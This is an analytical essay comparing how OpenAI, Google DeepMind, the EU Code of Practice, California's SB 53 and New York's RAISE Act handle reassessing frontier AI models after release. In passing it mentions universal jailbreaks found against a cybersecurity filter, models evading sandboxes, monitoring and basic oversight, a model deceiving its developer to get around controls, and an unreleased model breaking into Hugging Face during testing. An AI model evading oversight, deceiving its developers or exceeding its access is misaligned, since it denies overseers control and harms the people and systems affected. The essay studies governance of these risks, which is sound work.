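OpenAI says more about reassessing safeguards than about reassessing capabilities. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of version 2, describes "an ongoing commitment to reassess safeguards if new evidence emerges". The framework's own clause is narrower and calls for a review only on "reasonable evidence" that the safeguards are "not working as expected". A new type of attacker or a more capable criminal group would be reason enough to reassess under the announcement, but the framework requires evidence that the safeguards themselves are falling short.

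A lot then depends on what OpenAI expected, and the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a coding model released that February, shows that the expectation can be low. Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the filter that screens for dangerous cybersecurity requests and found six complete universal jailbreaks. The UK AI Security Institute took about 10 hours to build one that worked on 78% of a set of forbidden requests, given up to 200 tries at each. OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the jailbreaks its testers had found, because it had other layers of protection and would fix the gaps. It also acknowledged that people might find more universal jailbreaks after release, and judged that risk "sufficiently minimized".

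OpenAI's judgment may well have been right, since it can still detect and ban someone who gets past the filter. But because OpenAI had already expected jailbreaks and accepted the risk, a universal jailbreak discovered in March would not show that the safeguards were failing to work as expected. To meet that test, a critic would probably have to show that the other safeguards had failed too, for instance that OpenAI was slow to fix known jailbreaks or that banned users kept coming back.

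An appendix to version 2 gives examples of evidence that OpenAI would find relevant. For misuse, it lists how common jailbreaks were in past deployments, how long a new one takes to patch, and the record of the teams that detect abuse. For misalignment, where a model acts against its developers' intentions, it lists user reports and monitoring, and says that trying to escape a container or lying to please a user would count against the model's safety. These would make decent reassessment triggers if OpenAI attached numbers to them and committed to act on the results, but it does neither and describes the whole appendix as illustrative.

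### Who decides, and how fast

The Safety Advisory Group sends its recommendations to OpenAI's chief executive or a designee, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process and can review decisions and demand reports. The board can also overrule the final decision and order a different course.

The advisory group isn't very independent. Leadership appoints its members and chair for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and can make decisions without the group, which, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This was also true under the beta, but the beta gave the board more power through two provisions that Version 2 omits. Leadership was to consult the board on appointments to the group, and the board would receive the relevant documents without having to ask.

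AI Lab Watch doesn't expect the group, the committee or the board to object successfully, so it advises assuming that OpenAI will do whatever its leadership wants. This may be too cynical, but little in the text of version 2 refutes it. If leadership doesn't want to reopen a determination, only the board can force it to.

OpenAI can use a fast track when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. The framework's example is "a change in our understanding of model safety that requires urgent response". This is the closest version 2 comes to covering a discovery about the capabilities of an unchanged, released model. Under the fast track, the Safety Advisory Group handles the report urgently, and its chair coordinates with leadership on any immediate reaction. However, the fast track is for rare and severe cases, and it speeds up the handling of a report that somebody has already decided to write.

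In the beta, the Preparedness team had the job of monitoring misuse and asking for a fast track. In version 2, OpenAI writes only that "we" can ask for one. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists. Version 2 gives the team no duties by name, so disbanding it would not have violated the framework.

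### If a rival is less careful

Version 2 also has a trigger for weakening safeguards. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and without comparable protections, OpenAI could lower the level of safeguards it requires in that area. It would first have to "rigorously confirm" the release. It would then have to judge that lowering the requirement doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are.

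This clause is one of the few in version 2 that require OpenAI to tell the public when it has revised a judgment. AI Lab Watch liked the clause for roughly this reason. It didn't trust OpenAI to stay ahead of the rival, but thought a promise to acknowledge the change publicly and provide evidence was better than nothing. It also thought the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate.

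When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary deployment, it also considers "the baseline risk from other deployments", including what other companies have released and how well they protect it. A rival's dangerous release could therefore make the group more willing to accept the safeguards on OpenAI's next model, even if OpenAI doesn't invoke the special clause. OpenAI has to announce an adjustment only if it invokes that clause.

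### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex, released on February 5, 2026, was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the threshold, but the model passed the bar on all three cybersecurity tests, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability and took precautions. In the test that used a simulated network, the model passed 80% of the scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.

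The dispute is about which precautions OpenAI was required to take. A table in version 2 of the framework lists the risk at each threshold in one column and the safeguards in the next. For High cybersecurity, the safeguards column includes protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and mentions no further condition. The risk column says that a model able to get around OpenAI's own sandboxes and monitoring could undermine the company's control of every other risk. That sentence begins "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", meaning the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for something like a serious cyberattack.

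The Midas Project, a watchdog group, relied on the safeguards column to argue that OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards because the model was rated High, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have them. The group alleged that OpenAI had thereby broken SB 53, a California law in force since January that requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

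OpenAI relied on the risk column. It wrote in a system card note that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had both High cybersecurity capability and long-range autonomy. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated such autonomy, based on proxy tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group. The company was confident that it had complied with the law. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the criteria didn't look ambiguous to him, and that OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting it hadn't followed its plan or updated it in time.

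The literal text supports the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI wrote other conditions into the same column, such as "for external deployment", so it could have included this one too. A second table also says that a model with long-range autonomy and High capability in any tracked area may need a report on misalignment safeguards. If High cybersecurity capability only called for a report when the model also had long-range autonomy, that entry would already cover it, and the separate line under cybersecurity would add little.

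OpenAI's reading is still a reasonable account of what the safeguards are for. The column heading labels them "risk-specific", and if the risk arises only in a highly autonomous model, a less autonomous one doesn't need protection against it. AI Lab Watch had also noticed the ambiguity. Its review of version 2 said that High cybersecurity capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that they might apply only in combination with long-range autonomy. AI Lab Watch was hostile to OpenAI and had no stake in GPT-5.3-Codex, so OpenAI probably didn't invent the ambiguity to justify its treatment of that model, though it had plenty of time to fix the wording before it mattered.

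Even OpenAI's reading still required showing that the model lacked long-range autonomy, and this is the weakest part of its case. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and no settled threshold, and relied on substitutes such as a public benchmark of command-line tasks. The card's other evidence is mixed. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular set it. But OpenAI wrote that its results in the simulated network suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy", and a US government testing center saw it keep making progress on hard tasks for tens of hours. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

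OpenAI couldn't rule out High cybersecurity capability, so as a precaution it treated the model as having it. It also couldn't properly measure long-range autonomy, but in that case it accepted the proxy results and concluded that it didn't need the safeguards.

OpenAI could have avoided most of the argument by writing a Safeguards Report. Version 2 lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims a developer can use to show that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, so OpenAI could have made its case about autonomy in the report and let the Safety Advisory Group judge whether the evidence was good enough. Instead it used the same case to argue that no report was necessary. The report might have been hard to approve. OpenAI conceded that its monitoring of internal use was not adequate for a Safeguards Report, because it checked the model's actions only afterward and so couldn't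 prevent harm.

The California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. In July, Fortune (2026) quoted the two groups on a different model, which OpenAI was using internally. Both thought that model had met the framework's Critical threshold on a plain reading of the text.

### The promised rewrite

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after one of its unreleased models broke into the AI company Hugging Face during testing and its upcoming model Astra came close to the Critical threshold. According to Constantin, OpenAI said that most of the text dates from December 2023 and no longer fits the systems the company is building.

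OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the April 2025 triggers still apply. The wording behind the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute also remains, although OpenAI promised in February to make its meaning more explicit. OpenAI is supposed to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it, so it can comply without changing the text. Outsiders cannot tell whether it has carried out the review. In May 2026, when it published a separate document on its legal obligations, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

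OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, hints at what the new text might contain. It argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The company offered guidelines for this, including for investigating misalignment incidents, and was still "working on a framework to codify these practices". If OpenAI adopts the idea as a rule, it would have to make its safety case during training, well before the Capabilities Report that version 2 normally requires ahead of deployment. That would help with models that are dangerous before anyone outside the company can use them, but wouldn't by itself address a released model that turns out to be more capable than its tests showed.

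In version 2, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached a Critical level. Because of the delay, version 2 was apparently still in force when Astra received its Critical designation on September 1. OpenAI had stated only an expectation, so it broke no promise. Version 2 also required OpenAI to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This duty is firmer, but version 2 doesn't specify where OpenAI has to publish the standard that would end the halt, or who outside the company has to agree that it is good enough.

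## Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework and its published record

Google began with a testing schedule, much as Anthropic did, and now decides case by case whether a model has changed enough to need a new assessment. It has published four versions of its Frontier Safety Framework: 1.0 in May 2024, 2.0 in February 2025, 3.0 in September 2025 and 3.1 in April 2026. Google DeepMind's list of versions still ended with 3.1 in late July 2026, and no later version appears to have come out by early December.

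The wording on reassessment has become more detailed over those two years, but also less binding.

### From early warning to critical level

Google's main thresholds are critical capability levels. Each one describes the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm in some foreseeable way without added protections. For example, a model reaches the cybersecurity level if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". Google has similar levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

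Version 3.1 adds tracked capability levels, which are lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe. The two so far cover CBRN weapons, and stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches the second when it understands its own circumstances and evades basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model undermining human control. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of GovAI's staff, welcomes the tracked levels because they make Google manage risks earlier, but criticizes the company for not explaining how significant harm differs from severe harm in practice.

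Google tries to notice a model approaching a critical level before it arrives:

1. Staff run early warning evaluations, which test for the abilities needed in particular attack scenarios. They try to give the model the tools and scaffolding that people will probably build around it.
2. They compare the results with an alert threshold, which Google sets below the critical level.
3. If the model reaches the alert threshold, they work out how close it is to the critical level and draw up a response plan, usually centered on stronger protections.
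4. If the model has reached the critical level itself, the company needs a safety case and internal approval before releasing it to the public.

A model that reaches an alert threshold may still turn out to be below the critical capability level. If it is, Google doesn't have to make a safety case.

Like Anthropic's original buffer, the gap between the alarm and the critical level has to cover the progress a developer makes between rounds of testing. In version 1.0, Google aimed to test its models every time effective compute grew sixfold and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to design the tests so that a model would set off the alarm before it came within one such interval of a critical level.

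Version 2.0 dropped the numbers. Google now intended to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that looked exceptionally more capable than its predecessors. But Google kept the reasoning. According to its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company can assume that no model it develops before the next regular round will reach the critical level. Outsiders can't check this assumption without knowing the time between rounds and the gap between the alert threshold and the critical level. Google's descriptions of that gap also don't quite match, since the model card places the alert thresholds "significantly below" the critical levels, while the glossary to version 3.1 places them "marginally earlier".

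### Raising the alarm threshold

Under version 3.1, a response plan can end with Google moving the alert threshold that a model has just reached, if Google judges that the model's risks are still acceptable and that its capabilities "remain distant" from the critical level. In versions 2.0 and 3.0, the suggested response to a model far from the critical level was to add capability tests.

Early warning evaluations only approximate real attacks, so a model can reach an alert threshold too early. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached Google's cybersecurity alert threshold in spring 2025, when it could solve 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a benchmark of hacking skills. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 but failed all 13 challenges in a new set that simulates complete attacks. If the new set is closer to what a real attacker has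 to do, every future model will reach the old threshold, and it will no longer help staff identify the dangerous ones. Google can also make the threshold more cautious if faster progress makes the gap look too small.

Still, when a model reaches the alert threshold, Google may move the threshold, and it makes that decision while wanting to release the model. Google doesn't have to publish the old threshold or the new one. If it reports that next year's model is below the threshold, a reader won't necessarily know whether the model is less worrying or the threshold is higher.

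### A new version of an old model

Google has to carry out a full critical capability assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. Low-risk releases, such as to a few trusted testers, are exempt provided the company would accept the remaining risk even if the model had reached a threshold.

Later versions of the same model face a two-part test, which echoes the EU's code of practice. Google will assess a new version in full only if:

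- the version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance", and
- Google believes that the increase "could materially undermine" its case for accepting the model's risks.

To apply the first part, staff take checkpoints (saved copies of the model) at the end of a round of post-training and compare them with the last checkpoint that went through a full assessment. They look at the model's origin, size, input types and scores on general benchmarks. Because the comparison goes back to the last full assessment, a string of small updates can add up to a material increase even if no single update would be one.

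For the second part, staff may run lighter versions of the early warning evaluations to check that the model is still below the thresholds. If it is, Google can release the new version based on the old assessment.

Version 3.0 had only the first part. Google promised a further risk assessment whenever a new version of a model had meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and explained that such a change might have undermined the case for accepting the risk. Version 3.1 made this explanation an extra condition, so a large jump in performance no longer leads to a full assessment unless Google also believes the jump might have undermined that case.

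I doubt the difference matters much, because version 3.0 also let Google skip any step where an earlier risk assessment was "still appropriate".

The condition also sensibly avoids repeating the weapons tests when a model has materially improved only in an unrelated skill, such as Swahili.

The second part is partly circular, which is the harder problem. The purpose of the full assessment is to find out whether a model has reached a critical capability level (CCL), but the glossary's example of a qualifying increase is a new version "reaching a CCL that the previous version of the model had not reached". The lighter tests help, but they are optional, and a quick automated benchmark may miss what experts would find in a longer examination.

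Version 3.1 is stricter in one respect. Under version 3.0, Google had to reassess new versions of a model only "until the model is retired or we deploy a more capable model". Version 3.1 removes that limit, so the test now also covers updates to a model that is no longer Google's most capable.

Like the release triggers at Anthropic and OpenAI, the two-part test does not cover an unchanged model, because it applies only when Google releases a later version.

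### After release: "will" becomes "may"

Google deals with unchanged models in a separate clause on what happens after deployment, and its verbs have weakened since version 2.0.

| | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 | Version 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety case after release | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring" | "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring" |
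| Also covered | Safeguards, which "may be updated" | Mitigations, on the same terms | Mitigations and residual risk assessments, on the same terms |
| Regular review | Mitigations "should be reviewed periodically" | None | Periodic, but only for models at the stealth and situational awareness level |
| Who reviews a revised safety case | Not stated | "the appropriate governance function" | The same |
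| If protections aren't ready | The response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold" | No such sentence | No such sentence |

In version 2.0, Google committed to updating the safety case but kept discretion over whether to update the safeguards. Since version 3.0, it has had discretion over both. The clause now uses "will" only to say that Google will send material updates to a safety case to "the appropriate governance function" for review. This is an addition, since version 2.0 required a review only before release, but it applies only if Google chooses to make an update and judges it material.

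Version 3.1 also lists incidents as a source of evidence and extends the clause to residual risk assessments. Under the new wording, the review "might result in updates to the related residual risk assessment or safety case". So Google may revise a safety case, must submit the revision for review if it is material, and might revise the safety case again after that review.

Version 1.0 had no clause of this kind, but one of its aims could have become a firmer one. For its second tier of protections, Google aimed to keep the number of incidents "below a prespecified amount". With such a figure, Google could tell when its safeguards had failed, and others could too if Google published it. In version 2.0, Google folded this tier into a general process and left the figure out. It also softened its language on pausing. Under version 1.0, if a model triggered a warning before protections were ready,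 Google "would" put deployment or development on hold or add further protocols, such as more precise tests. Under version 2.0, a response plan "may involve" a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 have no equivalent, although a model at a critical level still needs internal approval before release.

A larger gap is that the clause belongs to the process for models that have reached a tracked or critical level, so it doesn't apply to a model that Google has wrongly cleared. Elsewhere in version 3.1, Google says that it manages risk "both before and after deployment" and considers evidence from monitoring when it assesses capabilities, but only "as appropriate".

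Two provisions do better. Once a model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level, Google "will carry out periodic residual risk assessments" of the danger from misalignment, including from high-risk uses inside the company. The provision gives no interval, but it commits Google to these assessments without requiring new evidence first. The second provision defines the critical level for accelerating AI research, which a model reaches when it "has been used" to speed up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. Google can establish this only by looking at what happens when its researchers use the model. A model could therefore cross the threshold months after its assessment, without any change to its weights, because staff had learned to use it more effectively.

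### Who decides

Under version 2.0, when a model reached an alert threshold, the response plan went for approval to bodies "such as" the Google DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Google DeepMind Responsibility and Safety Council and the Google Trust & Compliance Council. The AGI Safety Council also had to periodically review how Google was carrying out the framework.

Google removed all three names in version 3.0, and the governance section in version 3.1 doesn't restore them. In that section, Google says it has "clearly defined and allocated" responsibilities across the organization, with legal, compliance and safety reviews and escalation procedures. As the GovAI staff member's review points out, the section leaves out who makes which decisions, who can block a release and what happens when internal teams disagree.

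Google's reports on individual models changed in the same way. In the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, the Responsibility and Safety Council "made release decisions". In the Gemini 3 Pro report six months later, the launch went through "Google's internal decision making processes". A reader of version 2.0 could ask whether a particular council had seen a piece of evidence. The general phrase doesn't allow that, though it saves some redrafting when a company renames or merges committees. Under version 3.1, nobody outside Google has a right to request a review, whereas Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can order one.

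Google has also loosened the timetable for revising the framework itself. In version 3.0 it promised to update the framework at least once a year, but in version 3.1 it promises only a review. Google will do the review sooner if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it.

### What Google has reported about its models

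When Google DeepMind (2024) announced the framework in May 2024, it said the risks were beyond the capabilities of models at the time. Within a year, a Gemini model had triggered an early warning under the framework.

| Model | Date of Google's account | Cybersecurity | CBRN weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | May 2025 (updated card) | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Critical level not reached |
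| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | August 2025 | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Alert threshold reached, critical level undecided |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Alert threshold reached, critical level not reached | Alert threshold not reached |

Google responded to the Gemini 2.5 Pro result with a plan to test its models more often and speed up work on protections. Under this plan, it repeated some of the cybersecurity tests when it updated the model in May 2025. The results changed little. The new version solved 13 of 28 medium challenges, up from 11, and 4 of 12 hard ones, as before. Google didn't repeat the tests for CBRN weapons, AI research or deception, because the March version had stayed below those alert thresholds. This is roughly how alert thresholds should be used, to focus effort on the area where a model is closest to danger.

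Google applied the same principle within a single release, Gemini 3 Pro. It ran its full CBRN evaluations on an earlier version of the model, decided that the final version wasn't materially more capable, and ran limited extra tests as a precaution. The results didn't convince Google that a full re-evaluation was necessary.

The Gemini 3 Pro report also contains an unexplained revision. It lists the Gemini 2.5 models as having solved 6 of the 12 hard hacking challenges, while the model cards for 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had both reported 4. The increase may reflect a later version or more attempts at each challenge, since Google counts a challenge as solved if a single attempt succeeds. Two more solved challenges probably wouldn't have changed any determination, but a result like this ought to prompt the question of whether it does, and Google didn't discuss it.

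The pattern continued in 2026. ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary on a site that tracks companies' terms and policies, reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro also reached the cybersecurity alert threshold but not the critical level. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses that model against both the critical and the tracked levels. It found no significant acceleration of the AI research process as a whole, although AI was automating some parts of it with humans still involved.

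### Deep Think and the question left open

The closest case to a reassessment in Google's record is that of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that explores several lines of reasoning in parallel. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reported that the model had enough knowledge of some CBRN scenarios to reach the alert threshold. The results table listed "More evaluation needed" for whether it had reached the critical level. Google still released the model, with extra protections that it judged, in an internal safety case, to be adequate for the risks it had identified.

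Google handled the uncertainty reasonably by treating the model as potentially dangerous and telling readers that the determination was provisional. It has since named this status "cannot rule out being at the CCL".

Google answered in November, in one sentence of the report on Gemini 3 Pro: "our subsequent analysis confirmed that the CCL was not met". It didn't date or describe the analysis. By then it had also redefined the critical level. Under version 2.0, a model reached the level if it significantly helped an attacker with few resources, and so substantially increased that person's ability to cause mass casualties. Version 3.0 refers instead to attackers with low to medium resources and to additional expected harm in a set of reference scenarios. Google didn't say which definition it used to clear Deep Think.

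This falls short of a formal reassessment because Google completed a determination it had left open and cited no new evidence from the model's use. There is no known published case of Google reopening a settled determination because of evidence found after release.

Another effect of the new definition was that Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the CBRN alert threshold that Deep Think had reached, even though it scored significantly higher on a set of biology research tasks and about the same on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments. Google attributes this to the updated framework, which it calls "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". It had some evidence for this, since experts who tried to extract dangerous help from Gemini 3 Pro found that it mostly saved time and left out details an attacker would need. Google also kept its protections in place. The main change was in how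 Google measured the danger, but a reader who saw only the two results might conclude that the newer model knew less about weapons.

Google used later evidence about an older model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it assessed a newer one, Gemini 3 Pro. The evidence was preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which tested whether AI models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, helped novices with physical laboratory work more than the internet alone did. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google drew no conclusion from these results about its earlier finding on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

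### When the reports appeared

In the updated card, Google calls the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro "Experimental". Version 2.0 of the framework, then in force, required a review of the safety case only before "general availability", which Google defined as public deployment for production use without significant restrictions. An experimental release could fall outside that definition even if many people were using the model. Version 3.0 instead required the review before any external deployment of a model at a critical level.

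None of the four versions of the framework requires Google to publish a model's results or sets a deadline for doing so. Google said in the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro that it would publish a detailed technical report only after the 2.5 series became generally available. Outsiders with contrary evidence cannot challenge a determination until it is public.

The timing of publication has varied. The Deep Think card accompanied the model's release. Google first limited access to Gemini 4 Argon, as AFP's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported on September 30. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) set out the company's approach to the model's safety about two weeks later. A short delay matters less when only selected users have the model, because fewer people can misuse it before the evidence is public.

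## Triggers written into law: the EU Code of Practice and California's SB 53

Google's phrases "materially undermine" and "post-market monitoring" also appear in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which came out two months before version 3.0 of Google's framework. Under the Code, a company has to reassess a released model when new evidence undercuts the company's reasons for accepting the risk. None of the three voluntary frameworks requires this. California's SB 53 mostly requires a company to publish its own rules and follow them.

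### When a signatory must reassess

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the duties on safety and security. A company can use the Code to show that it meets the Act's extra duties, although following it isn't conclusive proof. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed the Code.

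Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The report must justify why the model's risks are acceptable and list the "reasonably foreseeable conditions" under which that justification would no longer hold. Anthropic had a similar requirement for its safeguards in version 2.2 of its policy but dropped it in version 3.

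The signatory must update the report if it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds:

- One of the conditions that the company listed in advance has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or access to tools have changed materially, or will.
- The model's use, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially, or will.
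- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model "or a similar model".
- New developments cast doubt on the old tests, materially improve testing methods, or otherwise suggest that the risk assessment is "materially inaccurate".

The example about testing methods covers a case that the voluntary frameworks leave out. Under the Code, a better way to draw out a model's abilities can by itself require an update, even if the model hasn't changed. The example about incidents is also broad, since an incident with one model can require a company to update its report on a similar one.

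For each update, the signatory has to repeat the full risk assessment, apart from any parts that are "still appropriate", and decide again whether the risks are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add protections, assess the risks again and, "as necessary", restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Code sets no numerical threshold for "material" either, but it leaves the company less discretion than the voluntary frameworks do. Anthropic's 30-day deadline for models in internal use starts when Anthropic makes a determination, and Google's test for new versions depends partly on what Google believes. A signatory to the Code must act if it has reasonable grounds, so a regulator could argue that a company had the grounds and ignored them.

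The Code also requires a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, later gains in capability and attackers getting around safeguards. AI Lab Watch criticized OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for lacking such a margin. A margin makes a determination less likely to become outdated, but it also lets a company respond to a new jailbreak by saying it had already allowed for one, as OpenAI could with GPT-5.3-Codex.

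### The six-month interval and the deadlines

A signatory must also send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months on each of its most capable models on the market. The signatory can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed since the last report, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a suitable reference model.

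The large exception for unchanged models removes their scheduled review even when the evidence has changed. The test of reasonable grounds still applies to those models, but somebody has to notice the evidence first. Anthropic's voluntary Risk Reports cover every public model, changed or not, so its policy is stricter than the Code on scheduled reviews.

Between full assessments, a signatory has to monitor the model after release and run quicker tests at "trigger points". The signatory chooses these points itself, based on factors such as elapsed time, training compute or wider user access, and must justify the choice in its framework.

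The deadline for an update depends on what prompted it. If the company deliberately changes a model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If it discovers something about an existing model, it should finish "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for an update, but there is no fixed deadline. The company must give the AI Office the update within five business days of approving it. To avoid holding up a release, the company can take up to 15 more business days if it supplies an interim report and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith.

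The deadlines for serious incidents are much more exact.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due after the company becomes aware of it |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

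A reasonable suspicion that the model was involved is enough to start the reporting period. The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. The AI Office could therefore know about a cyberattack within days but wait much longer to learn whether the company still considers the model's risk acceptable.

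### The same words in company documents

The Code's language recurs in Google's framework and in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI wrote to explain how it meets its legal duties.

| Subject | EU Code | Company document |
|---|---|---|
| Reassessing a model | "reasonable grounds to believe" that the justification "has been materially undermined" | OpenAI: "reasonable grounds to believe" that the basis "has been materially undermined"; Google 3.1: an increase that "could materially undermine" its case |
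| Reusing old work | No need to repeat parts that are "still appropriate" | Google 3.0: no need to repeat a step if the earlier assessment is "still appropriate" |
| Evidence after release | "will conduct appropriate post-market monitoring" | Google 3.1: "may be updated as a result of post-market monitoring" |
| Six-month duty | "provide the AI Office with an updated Model Report" | OpenAI: "determine whether to update the Model Report" |
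| Exception for unchanged models | Capabilities, propensities and affordances "have not changed" | OpenAI: capabilities "have not materially changed" |
| Reviewing the framework | "reasonable grounds to believe" that its adequacy or the company's adherence is "materially undermined" | Google 3.1: "reasonable grounds to believe" the same |

The company documents share vocabulary with the Code but require less. Google applies "materially undermine" only to new versions of a model, whereas the Code also covers models that have not changed. OpenAI copied the Code's main test almost word for word but will update its report only "as appropriate". It promises to decide every six months whether an update is needed, whereas the Code requires the update itself unless an exception applies.

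OpenAI has also widened the exception for unchanged models. Its version mentions only capabilities, so it might apply to a model that gains access to new tools, or starts deceiving users more often, while its underlying capabilities stay about the same. The Code's exception wouldn't apply in these cases, because the model's affordances (what it is able to act on) or its propensities have changed.

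OpenAI gives further training, riskier uses and serious incidents as examples of reasonable grounds, but omits near misses, incidents with similar models and better testing methods. Because the list is only examples, OpenAI could still act on the omitted grounds, and its softer wording doesn't release it from a Code it has signed. But the document is OpenAI's public account of how it intends to comply, and it suggests a narrower reading than the Code's text supports.

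### What SB 53 requires

California's legislature first passed a tougher bill on frontier models, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and then convened a working group to advise on policy, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025). He signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Mayer Brown, *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers*, 2025), and the law took effect in January 2026.

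SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must state the criteria that trigger an update and how the company decides that a model has changed enough to need a new public report. The company must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

These rules mostly govern the safety framework, so a company can satisfy them by updating its procedures on time without revisiting its conclusions about any particular model.

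The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) describes three duties that bear more directly on models:

- A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one.
- A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. It does this every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that it specifies itself.
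- A developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days.

SB 53 requires a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A company that reports such deception has more or less admitted that it underestimated the risk, but the law doesn't require it to redo its assessment.

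The same gap appears if a company learns in March that a model it released in January is far more capable than its report stated. The company hasn't modified the model, so it doesn't have to publish a new report. It would still be unwise to keep repeating the old conclusion, because SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that under SB 53 a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation "remains legally unclear". Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that the law provides only "disclosure of intent", where good governance would require verified compliance. The law does lack a routine check on whether companies keep their published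 promises, but this criticism slightly undersells it, since a company that breaks those promises can be taken to court.

Fining companies for breaking their own rules also gives them a reason to write vague ones, because a missed deadline is easy to prove, while a promise to reassess "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Like SB 53, the law relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports, so it is unlikely to add a duty to reopen an old determination.

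CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with the EU's rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirror existing industry practice became law.

### The documents written to comply

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a compliance document and kept their older policy as a separate, voluntary one.

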